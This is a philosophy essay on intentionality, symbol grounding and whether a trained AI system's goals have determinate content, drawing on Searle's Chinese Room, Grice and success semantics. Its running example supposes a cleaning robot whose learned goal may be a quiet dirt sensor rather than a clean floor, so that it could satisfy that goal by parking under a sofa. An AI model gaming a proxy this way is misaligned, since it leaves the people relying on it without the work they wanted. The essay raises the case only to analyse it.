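# What grounds an AI system's goals: intentionality and the circularity objection

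## Intentionality, goals and the grounding of symbols

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something. Beliefs and desires have it, and so do words and pictures. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Some hold that a symbol or an inner state means what it does because of the goals it serves. But a goal is itself directed at something, so explaining intentionality in terms of goals risks circularity. This matters for AI because engineers now build systems whose goals, if they have any, come from training rather than a written specification.

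Suppose a small floor-cleaning robot has a sensor on top that surveys the room, sends a signal while it detects dirt, and is otherwise quiet. Engineers trained the robot in many furnished rooms, and it now drives about removing dirt until the sensor is quiet. Most people would describe it as aiming at a clean floor, but everything it has done so far would look the same if it aimed at a quiet sensor. The difference would show only in a room with, for example, a low sofa under which the sensor detects nothing. A robot that aimed at a quiet sensor could achieve its aim by parking there. If none of the training rooms had such a sofa, what makes it true, before the robot ever meets one, that it aims at a clean floor and not at a quiet sensor?

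### Aboutness

"Intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or a thing, and the philosopher Franz Brentano brought the word back into use in the late nineteenth century. It misleads English speakers because it sounds like "intention". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains, intending is only one of the mental states that are directed at something, with a special role in bringing about action. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred are others. Somebody can believe that it is raining, which is a belief about the weather, without intending anything. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the desire for a mosquito to buzz off is directed at the mosquito and at the possibility that it will leave. Some mental states have no object, such as an anxiety that attaches to nothing in particular.

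Brentano was puzzled that the object of a mental state need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, whereas Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he did. Goals raise the same puzzle, because an agent usually has a goal before it is met. When the robot starts work, the floor is not yet clean, so its future clean state cannot have caused anything in the robot. Whatever directs the robot at that state must therefore depend on something else, such as the robot's past, its inner workings or the people who built it.

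### Content, and getting it wrong

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being the case or as what should be the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the content of beliefs and desires through two conditions: a belief is true if and only if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the person desires. A goal's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it, and stating that condition gives the goal's content.

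Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the contrast with a shopping list. A customer carries the list round a shop and fills a bag from it, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the bag. The two lists may have the same words. But if the bag differs from the customer's list, the customer has made a mistake in shopping, whereas if it differs from the detective's list, the detective has to correct the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs have to match the world, while desires require the world to match them. An AI system could have both kinds of state. The robot might keep a map of where the dirt is, which works like the detective's list, and another state that sets what the map should look like at the end, which works like the customer's.

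Two mental states can also be about the same object and differ in content. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for the planet Venus, but a person who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. So knowing which object a state is connected to is not enough to know its content. The content of the robot's goal is even harder to identify, because a clean floor and a quiet sensor are different things that happened to occur together in every room where it trained.

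The usual test of whether a state has content, rather than merely correlating with something, is whether it can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke from another source is not an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that this kind of correlation, which is common throughout nature, is not enough for representation, because representing something requires being able to misrepresent it. They contrast it with neurons in the brain's early visual area, whose function is to detect edges. If one of those neurons fires when no edge is in view, it misrepresents the scene. The robot's sensor can be described either way. If its signal merely correlates with whatever triggers it, a dark stain in the wood that triggers it is just one more cause, but if the signal represents dirt, the stain produces a false alarm.

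The test needs adjusting for goals, because a goal can be met or unmet but cannot be false. Its content determines what counts as meeting it. For example, a cloth might drop over the sensor while the floor is still dirty, causing the robot to stop. The robot has succeeded if its goal was a quiet sensor, but it has failed if its goal was a clean floor, probably because it mistook the dirty floor for a clean one. Its movements are the same in both cases, so whether it made an error depends on its goal.

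However, being able to go wrong is not enough to give something content. A heart is supposed to pump blood and sometimes fails to, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a heart is not about anything.

### The word "goal"

Some of the disagreement over whether machines have goals comes from the fact that people use the word for different things.

A goal may be a represented aim, meaning a state inside the agent whose content is the outcome to bring about and that guides the agent's actions. A person's plan to be in Lisbon by Friday is one example. An agent can have such a goal without any success in achieving it, as when a smoker who has resolved to stop lights another cigarette.

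People also use "goal" to mean a thing's function, which is what it ought to do whether or not it succeeds. A vacuum cleaner with a burnt-out motor still has the function of removing dirt. A tool's function depends on the people who made it or use it. The heart's function is to pump blood, and the body need not contain any representation of pumped blood for this to be so.

The word "goal" may also refer only to a pattern in behaviour. In this sense, a system is goal-directed if it brings about some outcome across varying circumstances, by whatever means they allow. A cleaning robot still ends up with a clean floor if someone moves the furniture or spills flour in a different corner. A thermostat similarly regulates the temperature of a room, although nothing inside an old-fashioned one represents a warm room.

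The cleaning robot shows the pattern in behaviour, and it has a function because people made it for a purpose. Whether it also has a represented aim is an open question. Observing that the robot acts as if it has a goal supports only the claim about behaviour, while accounts that explain meaning by goals often seem to need an aim with its own content. The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) objected to inferring such an aim from behaviour. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he discussed the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs, and asked readers to consider what it would take for the "hunk of metal" on the wall to have real beliefs, with propositional content, a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction. Searle thought people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes, so people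 naturally attribute some of that purpose to the tools.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's complaint about thermostats comes from the paper in which he published the Chinese Room, his argument that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could correctly answer that he didn't, because the programmers had given it general information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts in the field concluded that such a machine literally understood the story.

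Searle imagines himself locked in a room, doing a computer's job. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols to one another purely by shape and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he returns answers. In time he follows the rules so well that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that if following the rules does not make him understand Chinese, running them as a program does not make a computer understand it either, since the computer has nothing that he lacks. The program provides syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols stand for). In his view, any intentionality that computers seem to have is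 in the minds of the people who program and use them.

One of the two replies Searle discusses that matter most for a cleaning robot is to put the computer in a body, with a television camera to see with and limbs to act with. Searle answers by imagining himself in the robot's control room. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this and still only matches shapes. He concludes that the body adds no intentionality. He also remarks that anyone who makes this reply tacitly concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols and that causal relations to the outside world matter too.

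The other reply is that we know what other people understand only from their behaviour, so a machine that behaves as well deserves the same credit. Searle's answer is useful whatever one thinks of the rest of his argument. He is asking what we attribute to a creature when we say it has a mental state, which is a separate question from how we find out whether it has one. The same distinction applies to the robot and its clean floor. Even a good test of what the robot aims at would leave open what the test was detecting.

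The argument has always been disputed. Its weak point is the inference from what the man understands to what the whole system understands. Searle says that the man could memorise all the rules and still understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts David Cole's reply, which reverses the case. Suppose that each neuron in an English speaker's brain were conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons would find it incredible that their joint activity produced somebody who understood English, and they would be wrong. If so, the man in the control room could have no idea what the robot is doing and the robot's states might still be about something. The same entry notes that Searle's later restatement of his conclusion, in terms of consciousness and intentionality, goes further than a story about understanding directly supports. These objections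 do not remove the need for an explanation. If the symbols in a machine are about something, some fact has to make them so, and the rules for moving them around do not look like that fact.

### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad narrowed that demand to what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knew no language and tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find each word defined only by more Chinese words. A computer that has only symbols and rules for relating them is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols as standing for horses or hamburgers, but Harnad asked how that meaning could belong to the system itself rather than to the people interpreting it.

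According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad's problem differs from Searle's argument in three ways. Harnad set understanding aside and asked only how inner symbols could mean anything, he targeted AI built from explicit symbols and rules, and he thought the problem could be solved. He proposed tying the basic symbols to two kinds of sensory representation: analogue copies of what objects project onto the senses, and detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another. A system with "horse" and "stripes" grounded in this way could get "zebra" by combining them, without having seen a zebra.

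Modern language models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and compute with those rather than storing symbols with hand-written rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a corresponding grounding problem still arises, because defining numbers by their relations to other numbers does no more to connect them to things like horses than defining words by other words does.

They also observe that researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. Conversation partners ground what they say by making sure they have understood each other, and engineers ground a system's answers by linking them to a database. A word may be grounded in its relations to other words, or in sensory and motor representations, as Harnad proposed. Each of these four senses ties one representation to another and leaves open how the second came to be about anything. The fifth, referential grounding,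 is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, denies that the vector version of the problem has been solved but agrees that the referential sense is the relevant one.

The robot shows why Harnad's sensory anchoring is not sufficient. Suppose the robot has an inner symbol for dirt that is firmly tied to the readings of its dirt sensor. The symbol then has good sensory grounding, but this does not settle the disputed question of whether it is about dirt or about the readings. Adding that the readings resemble the state of the floor does not help, because resemblance does not distinguish finely enough between possible objects of thought. In Wittgenstein's example, a picture of a man walking up a hill looks just as much like a man walking backwards down it, yet a thought about one is not a thought about the other.

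From here on, "grounding" has its referential sense, extended to goals. To ask what grounds a goal is to ask what gives the goal its satisfaction condition.

### What training adds

The claim that a trained system's goal is whatever the engineers trained it to do can mean several different things.

The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action given what it has observed. "Turn towards the side with the stronger dirt signal" might describe part of it, although in a neural network the policy consists of many numerical settings, not written instructions. The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of the robot's behaviour. The engineers might deduct one point for every second in which the sensor detects dirt, and ten for hitting a chair. The training objective is the quantity that training is set up to increase, typically the average total reward per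 session. This is the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. Training adjusts the settings little by little to increase this value. The learned goal is whatever the trained robot itself aims at, if it aims at anything.

The learned goal is not guaranteed to match the training objective. The reward function is part of the engineers' software, and the robot will go on cleaning if they delete it after training. In this example, the reward function also does not refer to floors, because the engineers could measure cleanliness only through the sensor. They wanted clean floors but rewarded quiet sensor readings, and the trained policy produced both in every room they tried. The engineers' wishes, the reward function and the record of behaviour are all facts about the robot's history, and we need a further argument to show that any of them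 determines its current goal.

The right answer may also be neither of these two. In a blog post that shares its title with their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that trained systems have states whose content matches no human concept, because the pressures that shaped these systems were so unlike those that shaped people. The robot might track some feature of rooms that English has no word for and that happened to occur with both clean floors and quiet sensors.

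This raises two partly independent questions. The first is whether goals can ground meaning without circularity, since a goal seems to need content before it can confer any. The second is whether the goals that AI systems learn have determinate content, so that the robot in fact aims at a clean floor rather than at one of the rival goals.

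## Accounts that explain meaning by intentions and goals

Paul Grice explained what speakers mean by their words in terms of their intentions, and success semantics explains what beliefs are about in terms of desires. Both explanations start from intentions or desires that already have content.

### Grice on what speakers mean

Grice (1957) began *Meaning* by separating two uses of the word "mean". If certain spots mean measles, the patient has measles. The spots carry information about the disease, as smoke does about a fire. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice wanted to explain this second kind of meaning, which can be wrong and which he called nonnatural.

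Grice first considered a causal theory, on which a sign means something if it tends to produce a belief in hearers and that belief tends to make speakers use the sign, where both tendencies come from conditioning. Putting on a tail coat meets these conditions, because people do it when they expect to go to a dance and onlookers conclude that they are going to one. Yet the coat doesn't mean that its owner is going to a dance in the way the bell means that the bus is full. The theory could exclude the coat by requiring that the conditioning come from using the sign in communication, but Grice called that circular, since communication is part of what needed explaining.

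Grice's own proposal starts from intentions. Suppose a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will suspect him. The murderer intends to produce a belief, but the handkerchief means nothing, because the plan fails if the detective notices the intention. Making the intention open is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and presumably wants her to recognize that intention. But he has not told her anything, because seeing the head would be enough to convince her. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he thinks somebody is trying to inform him, not just doodling.

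So a speaker means something by an utterance, roughly, if the speaker intends that

1. a hearer form a certain belief,
2. the hearer recognise this intention, and
3. the hearer form the belief at least partly because of recognising it.

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Anne says "I know where the keys are", intending her hearer to believe that she knows where they are. The hearer cannot inspect Anne's memory, so the reason to believe her is that she is evidently trying to communicate this. All three clauses hold, and the belief she intends to produce is what she means.

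Grice extended his account to requests by replacing the intended belief with any effect within the hearer's control. A policeman means something when he stops a car by waving, but not when he stops it by standing in its way. The general meaning of a word then depends, as a first approximation, on what people intend to bring about by using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice held that what a speaker means on a particular occasion depends entirely on what the speaker intends.

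### What Anne's intention is about

Anne's intention is about a belief in someone else's mind, and that belief is about Anne and the keys. The intention has this content before she speaks. Grice's analysis therefore replaces a question about words with one about mental states. This is circular only for someone who also explains thought by language, for example by holding that people think in their native language and that their inner sentences get their meaning from spoken ones. Someone who believes that infants and animals have thoughts without words can accept Grice's analysis without circularity, but still has to explain what gives those thoughts their content.

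The analysis gives machines very little meaning of their own. If the cleaning robot has a green light that comes on when it finishes, the light means "the floor is clean" because its designers intended users to believe this when they saw it. Grice took a similar view of traffic lights. He found it unnatural to say that a particular person means something each time the light turns red, but he thought the meaning still depended in some way on somebody's intentions.

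In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, Bennett (2023) tries to explain where communicative intentions come from. He argues that they stem from intent in general, meaning any goal that guides decisions. In his formalism, a task consists of a set S of situations, a set D of the correct decisions in those situations, and a set M of models, each of which picks out exactly the decisions in D from all those possible in S. He then identifies symbols with tasks, so that having a symbol is the same as having a goal. A situation serves as the sign, a correct decision is the sign's effect on whoever perceives it, and a model links the two.

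However, the content of a goal depends on which decisions are correct, and the formalism takes that as given. Bennett addresses this outside the definitions, tracing goals to preferences, preferences to feelings such as pain, and feelings to natural selection. On his account, two organisms can mean roughly the same thing by a signal only if they have similar feelings and experiences, because each works out the other's intent by assuming that the other is motivated as it is. Since language models have no such feelings, he concludes that they mean nothing by their output. He allows that a reward function could simulate feelings, if we set conscious experience aside. But the robot had a reward function, and we still could not tell whether its goal was a clean floor or a quiet sensor.

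### Success semantics

Success semantics deals with thought directly. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous.

Jamie Whyte developed the suggestion into a theory in 1990. Chandler (2006) sets out its central principle in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*. When a belief B combines with a desire D to cause an action A, B's truth condition is the state of affairs that would be sufficient for A to fulfil D, whatever D is.

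Suppose that Priya is thirsty. A brain state, B, combines with her thirst and sends her to the fridge, where she reaches for the jug on the top shelf. We can work out what B is about by asking what would guarantee that she gets a drink. The jug would have to contain something drinkable. Lemonade would do as well as water, so her thirst alone does not show that B is about water. But if B would also send her to the same jug when she wanted to fill a steam iron, the jug would have to contain water rather than lemonade for both trips to succeed. B is then the belief that there is water in the jug.

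This procedure relies on knowing what Priya wants. Suppose she goes to the fridge because she wants to feel cold air on her face. She walks the same way and opens the same door, but now the fridge being cold is what guarantees success, so B is a belief about temperature. Changing only the content of the desire has changed the content of the belief.

Whyte's theory has a matching principle for desires, under which a desire's fulfilment condition is whatever the actions it leads to are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true. This principle fixes the content of a desire only if the content of those beliefs is already fixed. If we consider only Priya's one trip to the fridge, we can describe her as thirsty and believing that there is water in the fridge, or as hot and believing that the fridge is cold, and both descriptions satisfy both principles. Whyte accepted that the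 two principles may not be enough on their own and looked for some desires whose content came from elsewhere.

### Whyte's repair

In 1991 Whyte proposed that the content of a "basic" desire is what satisfies it and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. In Chandler's reconstruction, an outcome G is the satisfaction condition of a desire D if and only if

1. D causes some action A, A causes G, and G causes D to cease, and
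2. the ending of D in this way makes D more likely to cause A in future.

When someone wants chocolate and gets some from the fridge, the chocolate ends the desire and makes them more likely to go to the fridge the next time they want chocolate. The second condition is needed because a desire can also be ended by something it wasn't for. A glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition, but neither makes a person more likely to do the same thing again. Both conditions mention only causes and probabilities, so if they work, they explain how some desires get their content without assuming that anything already has content.

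Whyte saw that satisfaction and reinforcement don't quite determine what a desire is for. If a friend slips cherries into your handbag without your noticing, you have the cherries you wanted, but your desire doesn't go away and you learn nothing. If you want real cherries but can't tell them from imitations, the imitations will end your desire and reinforce what you did to get them. Whyte therefore specified that a desire is for whatever satisfies and reinforces it in normal conditions. He could not define normal conditions as those in which only the desired thing satisfies the desire, since that would be circular, or as the usual conditions, since people might usually be mistaken. He instead required that the outcome continue to satisfy and reinforce the desire however much the agent's perception improves.

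In 2007 Anandi Hattiangadi objected that what counts as an improvement depends on what the agent wants. Whyte could reply that an improvement is any increase in the ability to tell things apart, but the ability to distinguish subatomic particles has nothing to do with wanting cherries. A sharper palate might also change the desire, so that someone who used to like all cherries now wants only those with a particular acidity. I think the objection succeeds because it's hard to see how to exclude these cases without assuming what the original desire was for. The robot has the same problem. During training, a quiet sensor ended each bout of cleaning and reinforced what the robot had just done, but so did the clean floor that made the sensor quiet. A better sensor would separate the two if "better" means better at detecting dirt, but that assumes the robot cares about dirt.

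A defender of the theory could start instead from simpler urges about the agent's own sensations. An urge for a cherry-like taste ends when the taste comes, whether or not there is a real cherry, so the theory need not mention normal conditions. But then all the basic desires are about the agent's own states (which would favour the quiet sensor as the robot's goal), and the theory has to derive every desire about the outside world from these.

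Whyte planned to use the basic desires to find the content of some beliefs, and then to use those beliefs to find the content of the remaining desires. He needed this derivation because some desires, such as a desire to be cremated, can never cause their own ending in the way his conditions require. Chandler argues that the derivation cannot work. Suppose we have established that Priya's thirst is a desire for a drink, and want to find the content of belief B. If B never combines with any desire except thirst, it cannot help us with other desires. If B does combine with another desire, its truth condition also depends on what would fulfil that desire, which we don't yet know. Whyte could avoid this problem by using only the basic desires to define the content of beliefs, but beliefs would then be only as specific as those desires required, and B might be about anything drinkable.

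Chandler raises another difficulty, which is that true beliefs often guarantee much more than the agent cares about. If Priya's beliefs about the fridge are true, opening it will also turn on the light, which she may not want. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes a problem about degrees of confidence, in which Ida is 50% confident that a claim is true and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. Her action succeeds if the claim is false, so success does not seem to give the content of her belief. In *Still Unsuccessful* (2018), González de Prado Salas still regarded the theory's problems as unsolved. David Papineau, who also links truth to the satisfaction of desires, explains the content of desires by biological functions instead.

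### Whether language models mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the outputs of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no literal meaning. Their premises are that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain kinds of intentions, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have them.

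Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant even though no hearer interpreted it that way. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

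These cases show at most that intentions select one of the meanings a word already has. To extend the premise to all words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, that a community could have adopted any of infinitely many conventions for using them, and that a speaker has to latch on to one set. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about the trunk of a car in British English. On their account, a speaker doesn't have to think about conventions. It is enough that she has a concept corresponding to each word and that a thought made up of those concepts explains what she says.

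The argument for the second premise is based on how LLMs process text. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives each token a number and a vector. The vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or sport. The same kind of network can also learn from protein data or brain scans, and nothing in the network indicates which of these its vectors encode. On this argument, training on pictures as well as text wouldn't help, since the pictures are also converted to vectors. Finally, LLMs learn to predict tokens, so if they have any implicit intentions, they intend to predict the missing token.

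I find this the weaker premise. The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that the model starts with. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak* describes attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the relevance of the other words in a text as it processes each one. After several rounds of this, the vector for "bat" in a sentence about cricket differs from the one in a sentence about caves, so the model can have an inner difference that corresponds to the two meanings. The claim about prediction rests on inferring the learned goal from the training objective, and that inference needs an argument here, as it did for the cleaning robot.

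Hattiangadi and Schoubye can point out that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, so we cannot tell from a difference between two vectors what either of them stands for. But the same is true of two patterns of activity in Sita's brain. They credit Sita with two concepts that already mean the animal and the piece of equipment, without explaining how they came to mean this. Without that explanation, it is difficult to show that an LLM could not have concepts with the same meanings.

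### Borrowed reference and conceptual role

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen, who hold that a speaker can refer to something just by picking up a word from a community that uses it. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it, but when she repeats the claim she is still talking about Peano. LLMs also get their words from people who use them to refer to things, so perhaps their words refer in the same way.

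Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed the name's reference, because that requires an intention to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to belong to the linguistic community. They see no clear argument that LLMs can have this intention, or that they can't. If the intention is necessary, the account again depends on a goal with content. If it isn't, an LLM can use meaningful words without having any goals, but the words get their meaning from the people who used them first.

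Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without requiring an intention. On their view, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a name that an AI system uses can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name. This gives odd results for common names. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information a model associates with "Muhammad", the model refers to the boxer even when it uses the name while giving a different Muhammad his credit score.

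Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill appeal to conceptual role, the part that a concept plays in reasoning. This works best for logical words. Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers both A and B from "A and B", seems to mean *and* by the word, and an LLM can follow the same pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electrical circuit can follow it too, with a lamp that lights only when two switches are on. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B are themselves claims that can be true or false. This seems right about "and", but it shows only that conceptual role is not enough without other meaningful sentences, and whether an LLM produces any is the question in dispute.

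Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbots still seem to make sense by comparing their output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by reads the trail as English and in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge from it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", users do well to assume that the sentence is about the animal.

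### Inference and shared norms

The opposing tradition, which Leighton traces to Robert Brandom and Huw Price, explains meaning by how people use sentences in reasoning and hold one another accountable for them. "The cat is on the mat" entails that something is on the mat and conflicts with "The cat is outside". Anyone who accepts the first sentence can be asked for reasons and has to withdraw it if somebody finds the cat in the kitchen. On this view, competence in using sentences this way under shared norms is enough to give them meaning, whatever their producer intends.

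Leighton supports this with cases that Grice's analysis fits badly. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intending anyone to recognize her intentions. An official who pronounces a couple married relies on an institution more than on a private plan. A passer-by can use a note reading "It's raining" even if its writer scribbled it absent-mindedly. A follower of Grice could answer that the note gets its meaning from other people's intentions, much as the red traffic light does. The two-year-old is a harder case, because nobody else's intentions explain what she communicates.

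Leighton's conclusion is more cautious than the view that inference and norms suffice. He separates a sentence's role in reasoning from its being about the world. He argues that LLM outputs have a role in reasoning, since they support some inferences, block others and change under correction. For a sentence to be about the world, people must be entitled to treat it as describing the world, which requires that others can challenge it, that users withdraw it when it proves wrong, and that observations count against it. Pragmatists hold that a practice with these features is enough, while Griceans also require intentions. Leighton leaves this dispute open because he thinks we can explain how LLMs contribute to human conversation without settling it. He also says that LLMs respond to norms but don't take responsibility for claims.

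This makes the inferential account more attractive for words than for goals. A model could take part in a conversation about train times, and accept corrections from passengers, without wanting to travel. The passengers, who do want to travel, correct a wrong departure time because it would make them miss their train. Their shared norms may explain what "The train leaves at three" means, but not what makes a passenger's desire a desire to catch that train.

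## The circularity objection and the ways out of it

Grice's account and success semantics both start from an intention or desire whose content they take for granted. According to the circularity objection, every account that explains meaning by goals has to do the same, so goals cannot be where meaning ultimately comes from. The argument has four premises:

1. A system's symbols mean what they do because of the system's goals.
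2. To have a goal is to be in a state directed at an outcome.
3. Being directed at an outcome is already a way of having content, and content is what the account set out to explain.
4. An explanation may not presuppose what it explains.

If premises 2 to 4 are true, a goal needs content before it can give any to a symbol, so premise 1 cannot fully explain where content comes from, and something else must ultimately ground it.

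This conclusion is fairly limited, because a particular symbol may still get its meaning from a goal, as the cleaning robot's green light does from what its designers intended. The objection is a problem only for the view that content begins with goals.

### Circles and regresses

Suppose an engineer says that one of the robot's inner symbols means "dirt" because the robot uses it to pursue a clean floor. When someone asks her what makes a clean floor the robot's goal, she points to a target map in its memory, where no square has that symbol. But the map represents a clean floor only if the symbol means "dirt", so her explanation is circular.

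The engineer could say instead that the robot aims at a clean floor because her company wanted clean floors. This avoids the circle, because the company's goals are not the robot's, but it starts a regress, since we can now ask what gives the company's goal its content. The regress is harmless if it reaches a goal that doesn't get its content from another goal, but she hasn't yet named one.

In Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a learner with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary goes in a circle, because the dictionary has a finite number of words and its definitions must eventually lead back to words already looked up. With an endless series of dictionaries, each explaining the previous one in a new language, the learner would face a regress instead, and would understand nothing in either case.

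Circular definitions are a different problem from circular explanations. If a dictionary defines a creditor as someone to whom a debtor owes money, and a debtor as someone who owes money to a creditor, a reader who knows neither word may learn little. But we can still explain how people become creditors, because a single loan makes one person a creditor and the other a debtor. Conversely, two failing banks might each claim to be safe because the other has guaranteed its debts. "Safe" is well defined here, but the guarantees do not explain how either bank could be safe.

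The objector has to show that nothing outside goals and meanings supports them. Showing that we define them in terms of each other is not enough.

### Müller's two arguments

In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Vincent Müller (2009) uses a version of this worry against computationalism, the view that the mind is a digital computer and that running the right computation is enough for mental states. He asks whether the symbols that such a computer manipulates already mean something to it, and argues that either answer is a problem for computationalists.

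Jerry Fodor's "language of thought" hypothesis holds that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like inner representations whose simplest parts refer to things in the world. Müller's "short line" against it is that such a system needs meaningful symbols before it can think, so it cannot have acquired its first ones by thinking. If newborn children think in this way, they must be born with meaningful symbols. Fodor readily accepted innate meanings, but Müller observes that many others want the language of thought without them.

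The short line seems correct, but it rules out only one way of acquiring meanings. A system might also get them through growth, evolution or training. The cleaning robot did not have to reason about anything when a training algorithm adjusted its settings, so the short line leaves open the possibility that training gave it meaningful symbols.

The other possible answer is that the symbols mean nothing to the computer. Müller first defends the claim that such a machine could work. The philosopher John Haugeland had argued that we can make sense of a processor executing a program only if it responds to the instructions as meaningful. Müller replies with Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with one. A vending machine acts in accordance with a rule when it takes coins and releases a can, and a processor does no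 more than that. People can interpret the same switches as performing logic or as adding binary digits, but the interpretation makes no difference to how the switches work.

Müller's "longer line" is about how these meaningless symbols could come to mean something. The computationalist cannot appeal to attention, interest or intention, because these already involve meaning. That leaves causal connections between the symbols and things in the world. In the early 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that such connections help determine what words refer to. The word "gold", for example, refers to a particular metal partly because of how that metal is causally connected with people's use of the word.

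However, people's use of "gold" is also causally connected to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undetected fake gold. Müller draws on Putnam's later criticism of his own theory to argue that no causal connection stands out by itself as the right one. To single out the metal, we have to mention the speaker's desire to refer to that metal with that word. A purely syntactic system has no desires, so Müller concludes that it cannot acquire meaningful symbols. If computationalism is true, meaning must be built in from the start.

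Müller thinks Searle conceded too much in the Chinese Room. The man in the room understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it, whereas a computer does none of this. Müller suggests that humans and other animals can acquire meanings because they have something non-computational, and that desire is a good candidate.

But a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. If all reference requires a desire to refer, this desire requires another one, and we have a regress. If desires are an exception, something else must make them about their objects, and Müller would have to show that it could not do the same for a computer's symbols. Saying that desire is not computational doesn't explain why it is about something, because digestion isn't computational either and it isn't about anything. Moreover, Putnam's point concerns words, which people use deliberately.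 It may not apply to inner states, since nobody uses their brain states with the intention of referring to something.

### A ban on borrowed meaning

In 2005 the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a strict test for anyone who claims to have built a machine with meanings of its own. They call it the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition. Designers may not pre-install anything semantic in the machine, and nobody who already has meanings may load them in from outside. The machine may use its own sensors, motors and algorithms, provided these are not already semantic. A proposal that breaks the condition begs the question or, as Taddeo and Floridi complain about one such proposal, just moves the problem elsewhere.

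Taddeo and Floridi applied the test to eight proposals and concluded that none passed. Harnad had suggested that a neural network could extract categories from sensory data. Taddeo and Floridi object that if a trainer corrects the network's answers, the categories come from the trainer. A network that looks for patterns without correction still needs built-in biases and a person to check whether the patterns make sense. They object similarly to Kismet, a robotic head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kismet's trainer showed it a green object while saying "green", then hid the object until Kismet made a similar sound. The trainer had therefore already decided which word went with which thing. They add that for Kismet the word would be only a name for that one object, as someone might call a black dog "Blackie".

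Sun's proposal, another of the eight, relied on artificial evolution to produce agents with a basic kind of intentionality. Taddeo and Floridi object that a programmer would have to choose the fitness formula that determines which agents survive, so the intentionality would come from the programmer. This objection applies directly to the way engineers train AI systems today. If they are right, a cleaning robot that learned from a reward function also fails the test, because engineers chose the function.

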